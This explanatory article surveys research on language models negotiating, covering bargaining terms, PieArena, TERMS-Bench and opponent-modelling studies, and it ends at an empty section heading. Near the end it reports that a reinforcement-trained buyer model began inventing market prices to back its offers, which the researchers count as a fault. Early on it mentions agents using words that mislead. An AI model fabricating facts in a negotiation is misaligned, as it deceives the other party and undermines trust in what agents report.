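# How language models bargain with each other and with people

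## What a negotiation consists of and how models are put through one

A negotiation is a conversation in which parties with different interests look for an agreement that each of them prefers to walking away. People negotiate over salaries, house prices and supply contracts. Since about 2023, researchers have also had general-purpose language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, negotiate to see what deals they reach.

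A negotiating agent works for a principal, the person or firm it represents. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) list scheduling meetings, comparing offers and haggling over prices among the tasks that users now hand to agents. They point out that the other side may also be an agent, whose principal wants something else. In such a negotiation, an assistant that volunteers information and gives way at the first objection is pleasant to talk to but can get its principal a worse deal.

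To negotiate well, an agent has to work out what the other side wants, spot trades that help both sides, judge what to offer and when to refuse, and choose words that persuade or, sometimes, mislead. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers try to measure them separately, using terms from bargaining theory.

### One job offer and the terms it illustrates

Suppose an employer and a candidate have settled everything except salary and start date. The salary can be low, middle or high, and the start early, middle or late. Each side holds a private table of points:

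| | Low salary | Middle salary | High salary | Early start | Middle start | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 20 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Candidate | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A party's utility, u, is the number of points a complete agreement is worth in its table. A low salary with an early start has u = 80 for the employer and u = 0 for the candidate. A party's BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if the talks fail, and its value is b. Here b = 30 for both parties. The employer might have a second-choice applicant, and the candidate might have a job to stay in.

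The remaining terms follow by subtraction and division. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, define them this way:

- Surplus: s = u − b, what a deal is worth to a party over and above its BATNA.
- Total pie: P = s₁ + s₂, the surpluses of both parties added together.
- Pie share: s / P, one party's surplus as a fraction of the total pie.
- Normalized total pie: P / P*, where P* is the largest total pie that the scenario allows.
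- ZOPA, the zone of possible agreement: all deals with u > b for every party. It can be empty.
- Pareto improvement: a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

With three salaries and three dates there are nine possible deals, few enough to write out in full.

| Salary | Start | Employer: u (s) | Candidate: u (s) | Total pie P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Early | 80 (50) | 0 (−30) | 20 |
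| Low | Middle | 50 (20) | 10 (−20) | 0 |
| Low | Late | 20 (−10) | 20 (−10) | −20 |
| Middle | Early | 70 (40) | 30 (0) | 40 |
| Middle | Middle | 40 (10) | 40 (10) | 20 |
| Middle | Late | 10 (−20) | 50 (20) | 0 |
| High | Early | 60 (30) | 60 (30) | 60 |
| High | Middle | 30 (0) | 70 (40) | 40 |
| High | Late | 0 (−30) | 80 (50) | 20 |

Only two of the nine deals lie in the ZOPA. Two more leave one side at its BATNA, and Zhu and colleagues exclude these because a party with nothing to gain may sensibly prefer to skip the effort and risk. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 40 points, for a total pie of 20. A high salary with an early start gives each side 60 points, for a total pie of 60, the maximum. The halfway deal, which most people would call a fair compromise, therefore has a normalized total pie of one third, and moving from it to the other deal is a Pareto improvement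 worth 20 points to each side.

The gain is possible because the two sides have different priorities. The start date can change the employer's score by 60 points but the candidate's by only 20, and the reverse is true for salary. If each side gives way completely on the issue it cares less about, both do better than if they meet halfway on every issue.

That is value creation, which enlarges the total pie, while value claiming means taking a larger share of it. The two deals in the ZOPA both divide the pie evenly, so moving from the smaller pie to the larger one only creates value. A signing bonus that takes one point from the employer for every point it gives the candidate would only claim value. If a bonus of 15 points is added to the deal with the high salary and early start, the employer is left with a surplus of 15 and the candidate with 45. The pie is still 60, but the employer's share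 has dropped from a half to a quarter. The employer still does better than in the halfway deal, where half of a small pie came to 10 points. A pie share on its own can therefore make a decent result look bad, and researchers usually report it next to the size of the pie.

Many moves mix the two. Going from the halfway deal to a middle salary with an early start doubles the combined score from 20 to 40 points, but the employer gets all 40 and the candidate ends up 10 points worse off, so the change is not a Pareto improvement.

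A change in one party's BATNA can change which deals are acceptable, even when the contract terms stay the same. If the candidate has a rival offer worth 45 points, the halfway deal falls outside the ZOPA, and the high salary with an early start now yields surpluses of 30 and 15. If the rival offer is worth 65, the ZOPA is empty. The right outcome is then no deal, and a negotiator who signs one harms the principal.

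When price is the only issue, a party's BATNA sets its reservation price, the price at which it is indifferent between the deal and walking away. In Main Street, one of the PieArena scenarios, a buyer and a seller haggle over a small property, and the buyer's reservation price is $200,000 above the seller's. Any deal between those prices creates the same $200,000 of value, and the price only determines how the two parties split it.

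### Why bargaining tests theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute wants, beliefs and intentions to others. Researchers have mostly tested models for it by asking what a character in a short story believes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind or Message?* that scores on such tests collapse under trivial rewording, and that the model loses nothing by misjudging the character. In a negotiation, the other side's priorities are listed in a private table, so the agent has to infer them from offers and messages, and it loses points if it infers them badly.

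In the job offer example, a candidate who opens by asking for the high salary and says the start date is flexible has revealed most of their priorities. One who demands a high salary and a late start, then gives up the late start when first pressed but holds firm on pay, has revealed nearly as much without saying so. An employer who misses both signals will probably assume that the candidate wants a late start about as much as the firm wants an early one, so splitting the difference will look like the best available deal.

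This is attractive as a measurement because the evaluator wrote the tables. Li and colleagues build scenarios with five issues, each with five settings, and have a program score all 3,125 possible packages before the agents exchange any messages. Two issues matter much more to one side than to the other, one is a direct conflict, one is minor, and on one the parties want the same thing and only have to notice. After the negotiation, the researchers ask each agent to name its partner's top priority, rank the partner's issues and estimate the partner's limit, then compare the answers with the table.

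An agent's opponent model is its estimate of its counterpart's priorities, limits and likely next move. Hua and colleagues treat inferring what the counterpart wants and predicting what the counterpart will do next as separate skills. Acting on the estimate is a further skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce isolate this skill by giving some agents a ranked summary of the other side's preferences, which leaves little to infer. They then test whether those agents strike better bargains than agents without the summary.

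A good deal is only indirect evidence of a good opponent model, though. Two agents can arrive at the high salary and early start by trial and error, and an agent whose counterpart announces its priorities doesn't need to infer them. An agent can also read the other side correctly and still get a poor deal because it concedes. Studies that record only final payoffs can't distinguish these cases.

### From dialogue corpora to the usual test

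Researchers were building negotiation tasks for language models before chat assistants existed. At Facebook, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 dialogues in which paid crowd workers divided a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each worker, but each had different private values for them. Networks trained to imitate the workers wrote fluently but compromised too easily. They bargained harder after practising against a fixed copy and when they simulated the rest of the conversation before replying. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used second-hand goods from the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. In their 6,682 dialogues the buyer had a private target price, and their system chose a move, such as proposing $150, before putting it into words. Chawla,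 Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, thought the first task too bare, since people with no reason to want a hat mostly just swap offers, and the second too open to score, since extras such as free delivery had no assigned value. They gathered 1,030 dialogues in which people playing campsite neighbours divided packages of food, water and firewood, worth 5, 4 or 3 points each depending on the person's private priorities. Cosentino and colleagues describe later work with chat models. Fu and colleagues in 2023 had models haggle over a single item and improve over several rounds with feedback from a model, and Bianchi and colleagues in 2024 built a platform, NegotiationArena, for ultimatum games, trades and price talks. The three earlier sets of dialogues are still used, and Hua and colleagues train and test a small model on all of them.

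In the usual test today, each agent receives private instructions that give its role, the open issues, the points or money each term is worth to it, and its BATNA. The two agents exchange messages up to a limit (six rounds in PieArena). If they agree, the terms go into a fixed format, and in PieArena both sides must submit the same terms for the deal to count. A program then scores the terms using each side's formula, so no one has to judge who negotiated well. If they reach the limit without agreeing, or if either side walks away, each side gets its BATNA.

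Studies differ in how many terms the formula includes. Cosentino and colleagues use a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery time, trade-in value and warranty. They draw the weights at random for each trial, so a general idea of what car buyers want helps an agent only partly. Other studies include only price.

The score for failing to reach a deal determines what a test can detect. Lewis and colleagues gave both sides zero for no deal. No agreement could score below zero, so an agent that accepted every offer never did worse than it would have by refusing. Chawla and colleagues gave 5 points, out of a possible 36, for walking away. Cosentino and colleagues set each agent's limit at the worst contract its role allows, so nearly any permitted deal meets it. These set-ups put little weight on knowing when to leave. Giving each side a private BATNA of real value tests that skill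 more, and a scenario with an empty ZOPA tests it most directly.

The standard test also removes one difficulty, because the prompt gives the agent its principal's exact preferences. A real employer has rarely decided how many euros of salary an earlier start is worth, so an agent for that employer would first have to find out. Zhu and colleagues say their benchmark leaves such ambiguous preferences to later work.

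### Who sits on the other side

The same scenario can answer quite different questions depending on the counterpart.

In mirror-play, two copies of one model, or two people from the same group, negotiate with each other. Neither side faces a stronger opponent, so the total pie shows how well this kind of negotiator finds joint gains with its own kind. Pie shares are almost useless for evaluation here, because the two sides' shares always average one half, however well the model negotiates. The result also may not hold against other opponents. Two copies have the same habits, so if both state their priorities in the first message, they will find good trades quickly. Against a counterpart that hides its own priorities and uses what it learns, the same openness could lead to a smaller share.

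Cross-play sets two different models against each other, and the result of interest is the share of the pie each one gets. One role may be easier than the other, and speaking first may help or hurt, so Zhu and colleagues have every model play every other in both roles and let each side open half of the talks. With 13 models, that makes 156 ordered pairings and, at six negotiations per pairing, 936 negotiations for each scenario. A statistical model then turns the shares into a ranking that allows for role and speaking order. The ranking measures strength relative to this pool of opponents, and a different pool could give a different order. The share has to be read together with the deal rate, because it exists only when the two sides reach a deal. A model that fails to reach a deal in half its negotiations can still have a high average share in the rest.

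Neither pairing can show how models fare against people. That requires recruiting people, which is slow and expensive, and the samples are small and come from particular places. The set-up also matters. In PieArena's property sale, the students always sold and the model always bought, so any advantage of being the buyer improves the model's results. Lewis and colleagues told their crowd workers that they were talking to other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. People who know they face a machine may bargain differently, so results from the two situations shouldn't be pooled without considering that difference.

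The last option is a scripted counterpart, a program that follows a fixed rule and whose hidden values the evaluator knows. A simple script might always propose the midpoint between the two latest prices. He and colleagues gave one of their agents a rule of this sort for choosing its price. Every model then meets the same opponent, so differences in the results come from the models (and from chance), and the evaluator can work out the best possible result. But such a script is less realistic because it doesn't respond to a good argument or take offence at an insulting offer. A model that has spotted the rule can also exploit it, so a high score may reflect skill at exploiting scripts more than skill at bargaining.

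Some studies get part of this control without a script. Li and colleagues let two models negotiate freely, then question readers of the fixed transcript while changing one thing at a time, such as the reader's own table of points. The evidence about the partner stays the same, so any difference in the answers must come from that change. Hua and colleagues build an environment in which a language model, a script or a person can play either side through the same interface.

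### PieArena

PieArena makes the most complete use of these pairings in one place. Zhu and colleagues at Yale, Rutgers and Berkeley built its six scenarios from cases taught in MBA negotiation courses.

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Structure | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | The pie can grow | Mirror-play, by students and by models |
| Hire Talent | A similar job offer | The pie can grow | Cross-play; students against a model |
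| IP License | An upfront payment, plus a bonus if a regulator approves an invention | The pie can grow | Cross-play |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's job | Fixed pie | Cross-play |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Fixed pie | Students against a model |
| Site Purchase | The price of a site, with clashing demands on its later use | Empty ZOPA | Screening of models |

In IP License, the inventor and the firm can both gain from an unusual source, their disagreement about the future. The inventor thinks approval is likely and the firm thinks it is unlikely, so a bonus payable only on approval is worth more to the inventor than the firm expects it to cost. The employer and the candidate gain in a similar way from their different priorities.

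Each model plays in two modes. In base mode, it receives only its instructions and the conversation so far. In pro mode, it works inside a harness, a set of prompts and program steps that make it prepare before each message. It first updates its notes on the offers made and on what the other side seems to want and refuse, then drafts a goal and a candidate offer for the round. The other side can't see the notes or drafts. Comparing the two modes shows what the harness adds to the model's unaided ability.

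To choose their models, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models through one connection. They dropped 94 because of technical failures and timeouts. Each of the other 232 played Site Purchase against itself six times, and 83 were cut for failing at least once to walk away from a deal that could not work. The remaining 149 each played SnyderMed against themselves six times. Twenty qualified by reaching a deal in every run, with matching terms on both sides, no broken constraints and both parties above their BATNAs. The researchers then dropped unstable, slow or near-duplicate models and added newly released ones, for a final set of 13.

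The screening selects models that can finish a negotiation without blundering, and six flawless runs out of six is a demanding standard. Averages over the 13 models therefore probably overstate how well an arbitrary chat model would have done at the time, although none of the tests rewards a model for increasing the total value or winning a large share of it.

This pool produced over 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating with models. The human data is much smaller, with 167 sessions at one business school: 23 pairs of students negotiated SnyderMed with each other, 89 students sold the Main Street property to GPT-5, and 55 students negotiated Hire Talent with the same model. The human baseline for joint gains comes only from the 23 pairs, so small differences in joint gains between a model and the students don't mean much.

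The 13 models are GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google; four versions of Grok from xAI; and ERNIE 4.5 from Baidu. All 13 came out in 2025. Most published results on negotiation concern models from that year and early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. Repeating the study exactly may already be difficult, because five of the 13 ran under undated names, which a provider can reassign to an updated model.

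## Inferring what the other side wants, and using it

An agent with an opponent model uses each offer it receives to revise its estimate of how much weight the other side puts on each issue. From those weights, it predicts how the other side would answer various proposals, then makes the proposal with the best expected result for its principal. It treats the answer as new evidence and repeats the process. An agent can go wrong at any of these steps, and most of the research below investigates which one language models get wrong.

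### A belief and the offer it leads to

Researchers in automated negotiation usually write a party's preferences as a weighted sum:

U(o) = W₁V₁(o) + W₂V₂(o) + …

Each W is the weight of one issue, and the weights add up to 1. Each V is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the party likes what offer o proposes on that issue. In the job offer example, the candidate could earn up to 60 points from salary and 20 from the start date, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

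The employer doesn't know this. Suppose it considers only two possibilities: the candidate cares mainly about salary, with the table given earlier, or mainly about starting late, with the two weights swapped. It begins at even odds. The candidate then concedes on the start date in an offer, and the employer judges that a candidate who cares mainly about salary is four times as likely to do this as one who cares mainly about starting late. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5 (0.80). A second such offer makes the odds 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (about 0.94).

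The ratio of four is an assumption about how candidates behave. If candidates of both kinds often feign flexibility, the true ratio is close to 1 and the employer should hardly change its estimate. The calculation also treats the second offer as new evidence, but a candidate who merely repeats the first offer tells the employer very little more.

The employer then predicts how the candidate will respond to each offer. Suppose it is the last round, so a refusal leaves each side with its BATNA of 30 points. The halfway deal is worth 40 points to either kind of candidate, so either would accept it, and the employer would get a surplus of 10. The high salary with an early start would give the employer a surplus of 30 if accepted. A candidate who cares mainly about salary would accept it, because it is worth 60 points to them, but one who cares mainly about the date would refuse, because it is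 worth only 20. If the employer believes with probability 0.50 that the candidate cares mainly about salary, the expected surplus from this offer is 15. At 0.80 it is 24, and at 0.94 it is about 28.

All three figures exceed the certain 10, so the employer should make the same offer before and after the two updates. A more accurate belief helps a negotiator only when it changes an offer, which here would require the belief to fall below one third. If the candidate had first given way on salary instead, the belief would have dropped to 0.20 and the expected surplus to 6, making the halfway deal the better proposal.

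### Recovering priorities from a list of offers

*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models infer what a negotiator wants. Four scripted agents, which concede over time roughly as people do, negotiated with each other in five domains with four to eight issues each, for at most 20 rounds per session. Eight language models then received one side's offers and the time remaining at each, but no conversation, and had to estimate the weight that side gave each issue and the value it placed on each option.

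The comparison methods were two older algorithms that need no language model. One of them, Frequentist, is based on the idea that people hold on to what matters to them. Each time an issue keeps the same setting from one offer to the next, the algorithm adds 1 − t to that issue's score, where t is the fraction of the time used up. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the weights. If a candidate offers high salary and late start at t = 0.1, repeats it at 0.2, and switches to a middle start at 0.3, salary collects 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and the date collects 0.8. After these three offers, the estimated weights are 0.65 and 0.35, close to the true 0.75 and 0.25. To estimate the value of each setting, the algorithm counts how often it appeared and divides by the count of the most frequent one. This estimate is cruder, since a middle salary that never came up gets a value of 0 although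 the candidate would give it 0.5.

The second algorithm, Scientist, compares blocks of offers instead of single offers, and it updates its estimate of how much an issue matters to the other side only when that side has conceded on another issue. This makes its estimates steadier, but the algorithm was built for long exchanges between programs.

Kuru and colleagues scored each method by ranking all the possible deals in a domain twice, once by estimated utility and once by true utility. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The fourth column below averages their results for the individual models.

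| Domain | Possible deals | Best language model | Average of all eight | Frequentist | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 240 | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Holiday | 256 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Fruit | 625 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 625 | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Island | 256 | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

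The researchers conclude that language models generally beat the older methods in most domains. The best model does at least as well as both algorithms in four of the five domains, but which model is best varies by domain, so someone choosing an agent in advance would not know which to pick. The average model clearly beats Frequentist only in Car. In Island, where the two sides' interests clash most, both algorithms beat all eight models, and Llama 4 Maverick's results varied widely around a mean of 0.58.

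The second measure was the root mean squared error, the typical gap between estimated and true utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models look better on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.13 in Car, against 0.24 for Frequentist and 0.21 for Scientist, and it beat Frequentist in every domain but Island. It ordered deals less accurately than o4-mini, which had an error of 0.23 in Car. An agent can pick the better of two packages if it knows their order, but it also needs to estimate a package's utility to decide whether the package clears the other side's BATNA.

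So models can infer priorities from a dozen or so offers about as well as a short formula can. That is respectable for systems with no training on the task, though the prompt helped. It included the hints that early offers show a party's ideals and that settings that rarely change matter more, which is the assumption behind Frequentist. Kuru and colleagues didn't test whether these estimates would lead to better deals.

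### Predicting the next move

A buyer who knows that a seller cares mostly about price may still not know whether the seller will take $5,000 now. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied how to predict such decisions when the other side is an AI agent with unknown prompts and code. They tested this on 91 agents that student teams built for a university contest in December 2025. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules. In one game the agents split a sum that shrank with delay, and in the other they haggled over a price.

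The predictor is given up to 16 earlier games by the same agent and a new game in progress. It must predict whether the agent will accept the current offer and, if not, what the agent will propose. The researchers tried the obvious method of putting all this into a prompt for a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own method turns each decision into a row of a table containing the offers so far, a numerical summary of the dialogue, and the internal activations of a small language model as it processes the game. They then train a statistical model on the target agent's few games and thousands of decisions by 13 other agents.

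They scored acceptance forecasts by the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 16 earlier games, the table method scored 0.83 in the splitting game and 0.85 in price talks, 0.06 to 0.07 above direct prompting. Direct prompting predicted the size of the next offer in the splitting game less accurately than always guessing the average. Adding the small model's activations to the table method cut its typical error on that task from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split. Adding them brought no clear improvement in price talks, because the history of offers already predicted the next one well.

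The small model's activations were more useful for predicting whether the agent would accept than the model's own answer was. Language models seem to encode information about a counterpart that doesn't reliably appear in their answers. However, Shapira and colleagues measured only forecasts, and an agent that meets a counterpart for the first time has no earlier games to learn from.

### TERMS-Bench, and what a high deal rate hides

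*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which measures an agent's beliefs and results in the same negotiations. The agent haggles over a single price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. Fixed rules with some randomness determine the counterpart's moves, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words.

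When the counterpart makes a new offer, it closes part of the gap between its last price p and its reservation price r:

new price = p − λ(p − r) + noise

The fraction λ is larger for an urgent or conciliatory counterpart and smaller for an aggressive one, so an agent can learn about its counterpart from the offers. Suppose a seller with no noise and a constant λ of a quarter asks $100, then $90, then $82.50. Each price cut is three quarters of the one before, so the cuts will total $40, and the seller's limit must be $60. The inference is harder in the real simulator because the offers are noisy and λ can also depend on how fast the agent concedes. Still, an agent that tracks the prices carefully should know more in round eight than in round two.

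Six families of counterpart differ in how much they react to the agent's behaviour and in whether their wording reveals their stance. Each family appears in three settings: an ordinary ZOPA, a ZOPA with a more urgent counterpart, and an empty ZOPA. Each combination has 100 seeded episodes, and every agent plays the same 1,800 episodes, so all agents face the same hidden types and random draws. The researchers tested 13 language models and three simple programs that ignore the counterpart's type. With each offer, the programs concede 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their own reservation price.

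They report six diagnostics. Three concern episodes where a deal is possible: the deal rate, the share of the pie the agent gets when it does reach a deal, and the product of the two, which is its pie share with failed talks counted as zero. The others are the rate of deals struck when the ZOPA is empty, the error in the agent's stated beliefs about the counterpart's type, and the rate of serious rule violations, such as offers beyond its own reservation price. A selection shows how they come apart:

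| Agent | Deal rate | Pie share in deals reached | Pie share overall | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 |
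| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | none |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest deal rate of any model, but a program that ignores its counterpart's type matches it. Deal rate separates GPT-4o-mini from the rest but barely distinguishes the others from one another. If the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) were $200,000 wide, as in PieArena's property sale, the difference between Doubao's share and Claude Opus 4.6's would be about $35,000 per deal. In a variant with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, while the best simple program earned $48,776 and walked away equally often.

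The counterpart's wording reveals its stance in two families but not in two matching ones. All 13 models got a smaller share when the wording was informative, even though extra information should help or at worst do nothing. The drop ranged from 0.009 (GPT-5.4) to 0.063 (Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20), and the confidence interval excludes zero for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues think that models concede too much to a warm counterpart and handle a pushy one badly. When they repeated the test with 11 of the models and real price histories for Amazon products, the drop was smaller for all 11, probably because a public reference price gave the agents something else to rely on.

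The accuracy of a model's beliefs doesn't closely track its results either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and a middling share, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and came fifth. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall share, calculated from the published table, is about 0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 13 models. The error in beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds of negotiation for every model except possibly GPT-4o-mini, and stance contributed most to that error. Unlike the employer in the worked example, who became more confident with each informative offer, these agents received informative offers but learned nothing they could report.

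Because the simulator is fully specified, the researchers could also give agents information about the counterpart's type in two stages. In the first, an agent receives the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule gives at each round. In the second, it learns the counterpart's true type. The researchers measured the improvement at each stage as a percentage of the gap between the unaided agent and a reference policy computed for this simulator. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed 1 per cent of the gap and the true type closed another 130 per cent, which put the model above the reference. The figures for Grok 4.20 were 18 and 82 per cent. GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited from either, and 98 per cent of its gap remained when it knew the true type.

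A strong model makes good use of the other side's reservation price when it knows that price for certain, but gains almost nothing from being 80 per cent sure of it. This suggests that models need more than better inference, at least when haggling over one price with a simulated counterpart.

### Giving an agent the other side's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues asked the same question about the ten-term car purchase described earlier. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving the ranked summary of the other side's preferences to neither side, the buyer, the seller or both. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The summary came with advice to always demand concessions in return for whatever the other side badly needed.

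They put each side's result on a scale where 0 is its limit and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who has the summary | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error and was almost the same (0.070) with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss is less certain because it is less than twice its standard error and was smaller with DeepSeek-R1. We can safely conclude only that the information helped the buyer and didn't help the seller.

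To check whether the agents had overlooked the summary, the researchers had a language model read each agent's private reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side. By mid-negotiation, roughly 70 per cent or more of the beliefs that informed agents expressed named one of the other side's five most important terms and got its direction right. Because the summary was in their prompt, this shows that they read it and kept it in mind, not that they inferred what the other side wanted. Agents without the summary also did better than chance.

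The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two quantities. The first, c, measures how far the offer moved towards what the agent believes the other side wants. For each term f that the agent mentioned, d is +1 or −1 for the direction it thinks the other side prefers, and Δ is the change in its offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

The second, g, is the average movement on the agent's own K most important terms, counted as positive when it goes the agent's way:

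g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

where θ_k is the agent's weight on term k. In the job offer example, an employer who raises its offer from a middle to a high salary, halfway along the scale, scores c = 0.5. If the same offer also brings the start date forward from middle to early, then g = 0.5 on the employer's top priority. If the start date stays where it was, g = 0 and the employer has made a gift. Good use of an opponent model should produce offers with both c and g above zero.

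That combination was uncommon. On turns where agents conceded something the other side wanted, the average g was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the summary, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. With Qwen3, sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they believed the seller wanted. In that pattern, knowing more about what the buyer wants mostly gives the seller more things to concede. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price for it. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it did either side's weights.

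Pushing the agents to ask for something in return for what they gave up did not make their deals more efficient. In a further experiment, both agents had to fill in a short plan before each offer, stating what they would give up, what they would demand for it, and the resulting package. Among informed agents, failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, one that can't be made better for one side without making it worse for the other, was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, which is no real difference. In one transcript, the buyer offers a 15 per cent down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replies by offering accessories if the allowance goes back to $5,000. Each proposal is a sensible trade, but the seller's would undo the increase the buyer had just requested.

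Cosentino and colleagues conclude that these agents can model a counterpart but can't turn that model into strategy. The prompts are a reason to treat this conclusion with some caution. They advised every agent to trade hard, but also said that reaching agreement is important and that any deal above the agent's limit is better than none. Nearly every permitted deal was above that limit, so an agent that follows these instructions will concede a lot whatever it knows about the other side. Both sides read the same general instructions, so the prompts can't explain why the informed side gained less than its opponent, but they may well have made the agents concede more readily than a firm would want.

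### Training a small model to infer and anticipate

Hua and colleagues tried to train a model to use what it infers about the other side. Their method, SocialRL, starts from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far smaller than the models discussed above. In one set of experiments, they split the model's reasoning before each move into three parts. The model states what the counterpart wants (INFER), chooses a move (ACT), and predicts how the counterpart will respond (ANTICIPATE).

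Asking the untrained small model to write out these parts made its results worse. Its average score across four negotiation games, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.454 to 0.353, and its score on the job interview game fell by more than half. The prompt may have hurt the model by making it plan around its own forecasts, which were often wrong. In tests of the separate skills, it identified the counterpart's preferences correctly 62 per cent of the time but predicted the next move correctly only about 54 per cent of the time.

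The researchers then had GPT-5.2 play the games and write out all three parts, and they trained the small model to imitate it. For comparison, they trained another copy on GPT-5.2's moves without the reasoning about the counterpart.

| Game | Untrained | Prompted only | Trained on moves | Trained on all three parts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
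| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.567 |

In every game, the model trained on all three parts beat the one trained on moves alone. Its accuracy at predicting the next move rose by about 30 percentage points, while its accuracy at inferring preferences reached only 63 to 71 per cent, depending on the game. Hua and colleagues compared versions of the trained model and found that those with better ANTICIPATE scores got better deals, while INFER scores made little difference.

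They give no figure for that correlation. INFER scores barely varied between versions, so they can't explain much. The result is evidence that prediction matters, but only weak evidence that inferring preferences doesn't. The table also suggests that prediction may matter more, because over half of the extra gain from training on the reasoning comes from Craigslist, a game about one price. In that game the seller obviously wants more money, and the hard part is judging what the seller will do next.

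The main part of SocialRL does not use explicit beliefs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and training makes the choices that led to good final scores more likely. Other groups have trained models this way for price bargaining alone, while Hua and colleagues covered six games, including a marketplace purchase and scheduling a meeting. Training a separate copy of the model for each game raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619. On the same six games, GPT-4.1 scored 0.625, GPT-5.1 0.619 and GPT-5.2 0.613, so a very small model caught up with much larger ones. The newer GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 0.708.

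In the transcripts, the untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3 per cent of games, and the trained one did so in 78 per cent. The untrained buyer also mentioned its private target in more than half of its messages, which imitation training had almost eliminated before reinforcement learning began. The trained buyer also began inventing market prices to support its offers, which the researchers list as a fault. In the scheduling game, a model without training on that game arranged a meeting 92 per cent of the time, but 63 per cent of its games ended with no value for its principal. After training, it arranged a meeting in only 74 per cent of games, but the share with no value fell to 35 per cent.

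These changes mostly protect one's own side by keeping the limit private, starting far from it and refusing poor offers. None of them requires a better understanding of the counterpart. The skills also transferred unevenly. Training on Craigslist raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, since both are price games, but training on scheduling lowered the job interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. A general ability to read other parties should have transferred more consistently.

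Hua and colleagues also trained a single model on all six games, one after another. Its average was 0.627 when they put scheduling first, where training on it could do the least damage, and 0.578 when they chose the order at random.

### Where the chain breaks

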